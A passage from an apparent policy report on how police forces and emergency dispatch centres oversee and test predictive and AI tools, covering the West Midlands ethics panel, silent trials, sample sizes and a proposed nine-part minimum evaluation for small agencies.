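Oswald and colleagues conclude that the panel influences the force's models. For example, the lab removed records of stop and searches in which officers had found nothing from a model that predicts serious reoffending. When members asked whether the model's inputs could reveal someone's ethnicity, the lab ran a test and reported that the inputs could not. Staff also said they now think about the panel's likely questions before they propose a project.

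Most of this evidence comes from people who took part in the meetings and would like to think them worthwhile, so the most convincing testimony may be a complaint. One police interviewee objected that finished tools sat unused while staff waited for a permission that the force did not legally need. Staff would be unlikely to wait if the police ignored the panel.

No public document systematically records, project by project, whether the force followed the panel's advice. The panel has a tracker, but several members found it inadequate. One hoped the panel was making a real difference, but added, "I, as a committee member, can't actually see that". Projects have stopped after critical advice, but a project can also stop because the data are poor or the officer who wanted it has moved on. There was also no clear rule for returning a model to the panel once officers had started using it.

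The reoffending model shows why a later review matters. It estimates the probability that an offender will commit a high-harm crime within two years. When the lab checked its performance between September 2021 and April 2022, accuracy was 92%, sensitivity 75%, specificity 93% and precision 38%. With $b$ as the base rate, those figures imply:

$$\frac{0.75\,b}{0.75\,b + 0.07\,(1-b)} = 0.38 \quad\Rightarrow\quad b \approx 0.05$$

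Only about one offender in 20 went on to commit a high-harm crime, so a model that flagged nobody would have been right about 95% of the time, compared with 92% for the actual model. More than six in ten of the people the actual model flagged did not commit such a crime during the period.

Precision had dropped since the first tests, but Oswald and colleagues found no comment on this in the panel's minutes. The minutes are not a full transcript, so members may still have discussed it. The lab rebuilt the model in 2022 and initially got much better precision. The lab's own evaluation had found that offender managers made little use of the predictions, which limited any harm but raised the question of why the force needed them.

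By June 2024 the lab wanted to add data about uncharged suspects. It argued that offender managers already used this information and that the tool was missing people they considered dangerous. Some panel members worried about the presumption of innocence and asked when the system might flag someone on suspicion alone.

### The latest annual report

The panel has since changed its name. The West Midlands Police Ethics Panel's *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25* links some of its advice to specific changes, which is an improvement. The clearest example is Andi-Esra, an AI chatbot that answers calls to 101, the British police number for non-emergencies. The panel does not state who built it. Members objected that callers might not realise they were talking to a machine, and the force now tells them. They also asked what would happen if a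 caller struggled with the language or needed 999, and the force let callers bypass the bot and reach a human.

Those changes are sensible, but the panel is reporting on its own success. It credits the chatbot with helping the force become one of the best in the country at answering calls. It gives no figures on how often the chatbot failed to recognise an emergency, which would be the best evidence of whether the redesign worked.

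The panel also reviewed the force's stalking model. Members were concerned that it could produce many false positives and false negatives, and asked to see it again after further development. In December 2025 the force listed a stalking model as in current use. The annual report covers an earlier period, so it doesn't show whether the panel saw the model again first. A public tracker could include this information.

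The report cites the BRAID study as praise for the panel's work and leaves out its criticism of the missing records.

### Objections to panels

Critics worry that a panel makes a tool look legitimate even if nobody follows the panel's advice. The annual report partly supports this concern, since it lists more than ten organisations that have praised the panel but has no full list of recommendations and outcomes. However, the force also published a unanimous vote against one of its projects, which it would not have done if it only wanted approval. Most of the community representatives in the BRAID study had never heard of the panel, so it can't have done much to win them over. Politicians and journalists are probably more likely to be reassured too easily.

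Volunteers have limited time, and the papers can be very technical. In 2019 and 2020 the lab's attempts to explain its statistics to non-technical members largely failed. Recruiting statisticians and data scientists helped, but other members now depend on a few specialists. Oswald and colleagues mention that British health research ethics committees expect members to do five hours of training a year. Paying members would also help, and might attract residents who can't afford to work unpaid. One community representative suspected that public bodies use volunteers to save money.

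Panel members read briefing papers and do not inspect code, which is the hardest limitation to overcome. They could not have found the error in the Most Serious Violence model from the papers, and would probably have missed the swapped probation formulas too. A panel could instead refuse to recommend approval until someone outside the team has rerun the test.

Panel members can also ask questions that a code review wouldn't answer. Before anyone knew about the coding error, they were already telling the violence model's team that a precision of 54% was too low to justify police attention to someone who had done nothing violent.

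Some police interviewees thought the panel went too far in this direction. They believed, for instance, that the chief constable should decide whether to use drones. Panel members replied that they could not judge a prediction without knowing what officers would do with it. The members have the better argument, as the deputies' home visits in Pasco County show.

### One panel for each force, or a shared one

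If each of the 43 police forces in England and Wales had a panel with ten members, they would need 430 volunteers, including dozens of statisticians and human rights lawyers. Many panels would review the same commercial products separately. Dispatch centres and small American police departments would find it even harder to fill a panel.

A shared regional or national panel could afford technical staff and would review enough projects to learn from them. Oswald and colleagues propose a "precedent bank" of past projects, their problems and the solutions. The bank would be far more useful if it covered many forces. A shared panel would also depend less on the goodwill of one commissioner or chief. PoliceAI, the new national centre, could take over much of the technical work.

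However, a national panel would be more distant from local policing, so it would know less about how officers in Birmingham use a list of names, or which neighbourhoods have reason to distrust them. Its mistakes would also spread further, because every force might adopt a model the panel had wrongly approved.

An agency could also form a panel from its own staff, as Fort Worth has done with its AI board. This is quick and cheap, and staff have access to the systems, but they would be reviewing colleagues' projects, and perhaps their own manager's.

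It is probably most practical for counties to share the technical testing and discuss locally how each tool is used. Ten counties could pay for one statistician to rerun their analysts' tests, while a few residents and front-line staff in each county question the manager who wants the tool. The statistician would still have to test each county's version on that county's own records.

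## A minimum evaluation for a small agency

A statistician who works for ten counties would still need a list of things to check. Medicine has several such lists, but the standards in emergency services mostly cover the people who answer calls. There appears to be no published standard for how a dispatch centre should test a model that its own analysts built.

### What existing guidance asks for

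*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a checklist of 27 items that researchers should report when they publish a prediction model. These include why the number of cases was sufficient, how they handled missing data, how the test data differed from the training data, and how accurate the model was for important groups, with margins of error. Researchers should also publish enough of the model for an outsider to run it. Collins and colleagues state that the checklist neither prescribes how to test a model nor measures the model's quality. A team could report every item and still have a poor model, but readers could tell from the report that it was poor.

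DECIDE-AI is a similar checklist for the next stage, small live trials of decision support. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well* (Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) reproduces its 17 AI-specific items and ten general ones. The AI-specific items include how staff learned to use the tool, how often they agreed with it, why they overruled it, which malfunctions occurred and what the developers changed during the trial. Few public accounts of dispatch tools cover any of these.

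In October 2025, APCO and NENA revised their joint quality assurance standard for emergency communications. *APCO Announces the Final Approval and Publication of Quality Assurance* (APCO International, 2025) mentions expanded guidance on AI and automation, along with templates for scoring calls. In the same month, APCO began work on a separate standard for AI in emergency centres. APCO lists training, cybersecurity, ethics, law and the mental health of staff among the planned topics, but not accuracy. It has apparently not published the standard yet.

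State rules are more specific about human call-takers. The Ohio Administrative Code's *Quality Assurance (QA)/Quality Improvement (QI)* (2026) requires 911 centres to review at least 2% of the calls in which a call-taker gave, or should have given, medical instructions such as how to do CPR. Including the calls with missing instructions is sensible, because otherwise reviewers would never find a missed cardiac arrest. But each centre's annual report has to state only how many medical incidents it had, how many calls it reviewed and how many callers received instructions, not how many mistakes the reviewers found.

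Reviewing 2% of calls is a lot of work for a large centre. *Long Beach to use new AI program to review 911 dispatch calls* (Buono, 2026) reports that Long Beach, California, receives about 600,000 calls a year, so it has to review 12,000. The city is handing this work to AI. CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes AI that reviews calls for accuracy and critical information while they are still in progress. An agency that adopts such a product should not let it evaluate another AI tool without human checks, because both could mishear the same callers.

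British police have guidance on models as well as staff. ALGO-CARE, a checklist from work on Durham's HART model, covers whether a score only advises officers, who owns the algorithm, whether the force can regularly recheck the algorithm's accuracy, and whether the rate of false positives is justified. In 2023 the National Police Chiefs' Council adopted a covenant that commits forces to principles such as transparency and accountability when they use AI. Neither document sets a minimum number of test cases.

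### What a silent trial can catch

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a Toronto children's hospital's test of its own model on new patients. The model used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which infants would need surgery. The researchers measured how often it gave a higher score to a kidney that needed surgery than to one that did not. On past images, the result was 90%. From August to December 2020, a separate team ran the model on images from current patients and hid the predictions from the clinicians. The result fell to 50%, no better than chance, and at the chosen cut-off the model flagged every kidney.

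The team first suspected that the patients had changed, since the new ones were younger. Adding age and the side of the body to the model raised its score only to 51%. The main cause was the image format. The developers had trained the model on JPEGs, but the new images were PNGs. When the team converted them to JPEGs, the images-only model's score rose to 84%. The team then retrained it with the newer cases and ran a second silent trial on another 202 patients, where it scored 92%.

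A dispatch centre could have the same problem if its phone system compresses live sound differently from stored recordings, or it might have no problem. Blomberg and colleagues report that Copenhagen's cardiac arrest model was about as accurate on live calls as on past ones. An agency cannot know in advance whether its tool will behave like Toronto's model or Copenhagen's.

Methods for silent trials still vary widely. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found that most of the 75 trials it covered reported technical measures of accuracy, but far fewer checked the model's output against the findings of clinicians on site. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that an international group, Project CANAIRI, is writing guidance and that its leader, Melissa McCradden, wants silent trials to become mandatory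 in medicine. The group had already called the lack of local evidence on performance, equity and safety a major gap (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025, in *Artificial intelligence in context*).

Such a trial need not be large or slow to arrange. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London ran one for six months on 1,052 admissions and calculated the results for each month (*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*). In another British trial, on chest X-rays, the software did not affect patients' care, so local governance teams could approve the trial as a "service evaluation" (*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*). A UK ambulance trust could try the same route. It is less clear whether an EU service could do so once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply.

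### A minimum in nine parts

The minimum evaluation below is a proposal that no regulator or association has adopted. Each of its nine parts responds to a failure or finding from a real project.

*Purpose, owner and stopping rule.* Before testing, the analysts write down what the tool is for, who is responsible for it and what result would make that person switch it off. Chicago police officers used a list of likely homicide victims to look for suspects, and a written purpose would have made it obvious that this was a new use. The stopping rule should contain a number, because a manager who has just announced a tool is badly placed to decide how many errors are too many. El Arab and colleagues found little direct evidence of how organisations retire clinical models.

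The analysts score the tool, the staff's own decisions and a simple rule on the same cases. For a crime map, the rule could be last year's hot spots. For ambulance calls, it could be to send the first crew to the oldest patient. The analysts need to compare sensitivity and precision as well as overall accuracy, because a rule that flagged nobody would have been more accurate overall than the West Midlands reoffending model.

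*The team tests the system on records later than those used to build it, and someone outside the team checks the code.* The checker rebuilds the dataset from the raw records and reruns the test. The coding flaw in the Most Serious Violence model showed that reading a description of the method is not enough. If no one outside the team can read the code, the checker can at least work through a few cases by hand and compare the answers with the system's.

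In a *silent trial*, the tool runs on consecutive live calls, using the equipment it will use in service. If it fails to process a call that turns out to be a cardiac arrest, the analysts count a miss. If they left these calls out, repeated server crashes would not lower the tool's reported sensitivity.

A minimum evaluation includes results by language, accent, disability and area. The Seattle memo warned about differences between these groups four years before the live prompts began. Every percentage needs the number of cases beside it. When Kwong and colleagues divided their results by postcode, the model had a sensitivity of 100% in three of the five areas, but these figures came from few patients, and one of the other areas had no infant who needed surgery.

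Many centres do not record a caller's accent or disability, but they can start with what they do record, such as requests for an interpreter, calls through a relay service for deaf people, and the caller's location. Staff can then listen to a sample of calls to find strong accents or slurred speech, without needing to guess anyone's ethnicity.

Simulated calls can help when a group of callers is small. The Nashville training simulator can simulate 100 types of caller, who vary by age, emotional state, fluency in English and conditions such as cognitive impairment. Chen and Ma report that its developers had expected to need more types of incident, but the centre's experts found the variety of callers more important. In *DispatchMAS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025), one language model played the caller and another played the dispatcher. Four physicians judged 100 of these conversations and found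 that the simulated dispatcher gave advice in 91% of them.

Simulations of this kind can show whether a tool copes with vague or confused answers. They are weak evidence of how it handles accents, because a language model that writes like someone with limited English does not sound like that person on a bad phone line. A better test would have local volunteers who speak those languages read scripts over the centre's own phone system.

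A minimum evaluation should check what staff do with the system's advice. In the Swedish ambulance trial, dispatchers followed low-confidence advice about as often as high-confidence advice. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes an experiment at Carnegie Mellon University in which experienced police officers corrected prewritten reports containing planted errors. They missed many, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. The officers knew it was an exercise and had no training in editing AI text, so they might do better at work. An agency can run a similar test by planting wrong advice in training calls. It should record separately how often staff follow correct advice and how often they follow incorrect advice, because a combined rate would hide any difference between the two.

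An agency needs a fallback for when its tool stops working. Copenhagen's model failed to process a quarter of the calls during its trial. The screen of a failed alert tool may look the same as when there is nothing to report, so the software needs to show clearly when it is off. Staff should also work an occasional shift without the tool, or they may be out of practice when it fails.

*Drift monitoring and an error log.* The Swedish trial's monitoring committee compared patients' risk scores with their later vital signs, and a small service could make the same comparison every month. Staff record suspected errors in a log, with the time and the model version. Because staff will not notice every error, the owner also checks a random sample of the cases they did not log.

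A one-page public summary can cover the tool's purpose, who built it, its error rates, the groups the agency could not test it on, and how to complain. The City of Long Beach's *Privacy Evaluation Report Card*, which explains the city's review of its AI product for checking 911 calls, is a good model for the format. It deals with privacy, so an agency that copied it would have to add its test results.

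### Three levels of checking

How thoroughly an agency tests a system should depend on how much harm an error could do before a person notices it. Software that can prevent a caller from getting an ambulance needs more testing than software that checks equipment.

| Part | Clerical help | Advice on priority | Diverting or refusing a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, owner, stopping rule | A short note with a name | Limits on misses and false alarms | The same, plus a limit on diverted emergencies |
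| Comparison | Time and errors without the tool | Staff decisions and a simple rule | The same |
| Test on records | 100 examples with known answers | Later records, with the code checked by an outsider | The same |
| Silent trial | Not needed | Until at least 20 serious cases have occurred | The same, plus pooled results from other agencies |
| Results by group | Languages and accents, if the tool handles speech | All groups, with case numbers | Callers from untested groups go to a human |
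| Staff behaviour | A few planted errors | Response to correct and incorrect advice | The same, plus follow-up of 300 diverted callers |
| Downtime | Staff do the task by hand | A warning on screen and practice without the tool | Calls go to a human automatically |
| Monitoring | Error log | Monthly results and error log | The same, plus continuing random follow-up |
| Public summary | A register entry | One page with error rates | The same, plus a notice to callers |

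For clerical tools, 100 examples are enough to find common mistakes. If the tool gets them all right, its true error rate is probably below 3% ($0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$). Someone could test an equipment checker this thoroughly in a day or two.

Descriptions such as "clerical" and "advice" can mislead. A transcript that goes straight to an ambulance crew does not belong in the lowest level. Police reports also need more than clerical checks, because prosecutors may rely on them and officers miss errors in them. Seattle's prompts should meet the strictest standard even though they are formally advice, because a dispatcher who accepts one sends the caller to a nurse line.

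An assistant for non-emergency calls belongs in the strictest level too, because some people call the wrong number in an emergency. Since April 2025, Richmond, Virginia, has used one that the city customised from an Amazon product. *Why AI Needs Public Safety Grade Location Intelligence*, a newsletter from GeoComm, which sells mapping technology to 911 centres, reports that the assistant fully handles 10% to 15% of calls to the city's non-emergency line. It also reports that independent testing found inconsistent transfers and handling of languages, and that the city does not tell callers they are speaking to AI, although NENA recommends doing so. These claims are second-hand, but this level of checking should catch these problems before launch.

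### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a tool for recognising cardiac arrests has a true sensitivity of about 85%, as Copenhagen's did. To estimate it to within five percentage points, a centre needs this many confirmed arrests:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.85 \times 0.15}{0.05^2} \approx 196$$

Cardiac arrests made up 0.66% of the calls that Copenhagen's model processed. At that rate, an agency would need about 30,000 calls to collect 196 arrests. For an equally precise figure on a group that makes up a tenth of callers and has the same arrest rate, it would need about 300,000 calls in total.

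| | Calls a year | Arrests a year | Time needed for all callers | Time needed for a tenth of callers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small centre | 10,000 | 66 | 3 years | 30 years |
| Copenhagen's model during the trial | 127,000 | About 830 | Under 3 months | 2 years and 4 months |
| Thirty small centres together | 300,000 | About 2,000 | 5 weeks | 1 year |

These figures cover only the tool's own sensitivity. An agency would need far more cases to show that staff recognise a few more arrests with the tool than without it, which is why the Copenhagen trial was inconclusive.

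After the first of the three years, the small centre's estimate would have a margin of about nine percentage points either way, which is narrow enough to identify a bad tool but too wide to choose between two good ones. The centre could also decide in advance to abandon the trial if the tool missed seven or more of the first 20 arrests, which would take about four months to accumulate. A tool with a sensitivity of 85% would fail this test about 2% of the time, while one with a sensitivity of 50% would fail it 94% of the time. A fault as severe as the one in Toronto would show up much sooner.

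False alarms are easier to measure because they are common. With Copenhagen's accuracy, the small centre would get about 26 alerts a month, about five of them correct. Within three months the manager would know that most alerts were false and could decide whether dispatchers would put up with that.

The 2% review that some states require is nearly useless for measuring sensitivity. In a centre with 10,000 calls, a random 2% is 200 calls, and on average only one would be a cardiac arrest. Reviewers need to start from ambulance or hospital records, find every patient who had an arrest, and check what the tool did during the call. Random samples are better for finding problems nobody thought to look for.

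A small centre can also follow up diverted callers. If it diverts a tenth of its calls, it will have 300 cases in under four months. Finding no emergencies among them would suggest a true rate below 1%. But a group that makes up a tenth of callers would account for only about 30 of those cases, and finding no emergencies among 30 people is compatible with a rate of almost 10% for that group.

### What agencies have to pool

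A small agency needs to pool cases with other agencies to measure sensitivity for rare emergencies precisely, get reliable results for minority groups, and prove that patients do better with the system. It can measure false alarms, downtime, sound quality and staff behaviour on its own, and it should, because these vary from one centre to another.

Pooling works best if the agencies use the same model with the same cut-off. If thirty counties each train their own version, their combined results show how well the method works on average but could hide one broken model. Each county would still need its own check on the first 20 arrests. Small agencies therefore have a good reason to build a tool together, even if each could afford its own.

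The agencies need to agree on what counts as a confirmed cardiac arrest and how they record a caller's language. Each can then send counts of hits, misses and false alarms for every group without exchanging recordings. Very small counts need care because they could identify a patient, for example if a county had only one cardiac arrest involving a Somali-speaking caller last year.

### Alternatives to a local minimum

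A regional or national body could do the testing instead. The Federation of American Scientists makes a strong case for national testing of AI tools that write police reports. The United States has more than 18,000 law enforcement agencies, about three-quarters of which have fewer than 25 officers, and few could test a product properly. The Federation wants the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Department of Justice, to develop a test method, apply it to every product and major update, and send agencies the results. Federal scientists already do something similar for facial recognition.

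Shared testing by a central laboratory would save thousands of agencies from repeating the same work. In the Carnegie Mellon research, error rates varied between AI products and between types of report, so the laboratory's results would help agencies choose a product and decide when to use it. But a model that two analysts built for one ambulance service may never reach the laboratory, which also can't observe whether the service's dispatchers ignore the alerts. Agencies would therefore still need a minimum evaluation of their own, though shared testing would make it shorter.

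National certification would add the power to refuse approval. Pennsylvania has a limited version of this power over its 911 centres. The Pennsylvania Emergency Management Agency's *911 Training, Certification, and Quality Assurance/Quality Improvement Requirements* (2026) bars the use of state 911 funding on systems that don't comply. A centre that meets only some of the requirements can continue under a provisional certificate with a plan to correct the problem. A small agency might take a threat to its funding more seriously than a voluntary checklist.

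Pennsylvania's inspectors check that centres have training and review programmes but do not assess how well staff perform. The state also does not certify the protocols that call-takers follow. It defines AI as a system "designed to" make emergency response faster, more accurate and more efficient, so a tool that slowed response would still fit the definition. To certify AI tools, the state would have to start assessing results.

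Only three of 1,357 AI medical devices with US authorisation had undergone an evaluation of their clinical effectiveness, according to HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026). That count came from trial registers and published papers, so it would have missed unpublished tests, and a device without a trial may still work. But an agency that sees a certificate could easily assume that someone has shown the tool helps patients. A certificate also applies to the version the regulator examined, and a locally built model may need retraining every year.

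A third option is to ban tools that score individuals. This would have prevented Pasco County's list of likely offenders and saved the Most Serious Violence team several years of work. Taken literally, it would also ban scores that help police protect stalking victims, and the Swedish ambulance tool, which scores individual patients and has better evidence behind it than almost any other tool of this kind.

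A narrower ban would be easier to defend. It would forbid police to visit, stop or watch someone because of a score when no evidence links that person to an offence. What Pasco County's deputies did would be unjustified however accurate their scores were, so passing an accuracy test should not make such conduct permissible. Police could still use a score to decide whom to offer help, if people could refuse it without consequences.

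Finally, governments could leave testing to each agency. Some test well without being told to, as the West Midlands data lab did with its model of community tension, while others, such as Seattle's fire department, do not track what happens to the callers they divert. The West Midlands lab already does most of what the minimum would require. The minimum would mainly affect agencies that don't test, and the public summary would let residents see whether their own agency does.

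### Delay, cost and ritual

The most serious objection to any required test is that people may die while an agency waits for the results. Copenhagen's figures allow a rough estimate of that risk. The model's sensitivity was 7.5 percentage points higher than the dispatchers'. If a small centre's dispatchers improved by that much, they would recognise about five more arrests a year, or fewer than two during a four-month silent trial. Fewer than one in ten people survive a cardiac arrest outside hospital, so a four-month delay at six such centres might lead to one additional death in total. In the Copenhagen trial, dispatchers who saw the alerts improved by much less than 7.5 points, and perhaps not at all.

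Waiting could do more harm with another tool or during a disaster. In an epidemic, for example, a service might reasonably start using a tool after a week of silent running, if it set a date to switch the tool off unless the full results were good by then. But waiting can also save lives, because a tool that wrongly diverts callers does harm from its first day.

Small teams may not be able to pay for the tests. Published costs for testing such tools are hard to find, but the hours can be estimated. If reviewing an alert takes 15 minutes, a small centre with 26 alerts a month would spend about six and a half hours a month checking them. Following up 300 diverted callers at 20 minutes each would take 100 hours. At an assumed $50 an hour, those follow-ups would cost $5,000, about a tenth of the $52,000 or more that Richmond has reportedly spent on its assistant.

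Preparing the data and writing the code would take more time than this at first, and a centre that is short of call-takers may not be able to spare even a day a month. Pennsylvania already lets centres with too few reviewers apply for a year's relief from its 2% rule. But building a tool takes staff time too. The team behind Nashville's simulator held 27 meetings in six months, plus site visits, listening sessions and a workshop. An agency that can find that much time for development should include testing in the same budget.

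The last objection is that staff will fill in the nine parts without thinking. Leonard-Hawkhead and colleagues examined 19 studies of AI for glaucoma, an eye disease, and found that they reported 84.7% of the general items on the DECIDE-AI checklist, such as the study's objectives, but only 30.3% of the AI-specific ones. This suggests that people report what they are used to reporting and leave out the parts particular to AI. It does not show that checklists fail, because none of the studies cited DECIDE-AI and many probably predate its release in May 2022.

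Official forms can encourage agencies to evaluate a tool without measuring its performance. Ohio's centres can complete their annual report without counting any errors, and Seattle's fire department left the metrics out of its assessment of the transcription app. To prevent this, each part of the minimum evaluation should produce something another person can check, such as a number, a dated log or a rerun of the code. An agency could report that the tool missed 3 of 22 arrests this quarter, for example, but "we monitor accuracy" would not be enough.

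A manager can also test the evaluation process by asking someone to plant a fault in a copy of the test data. For instance, adding the crew's findings to the notes from the call would make the model look far more accurate than it is. If the reviewer approves the results anyway, the agency needs a better reviewer or a better procedure before it relies on the next test.
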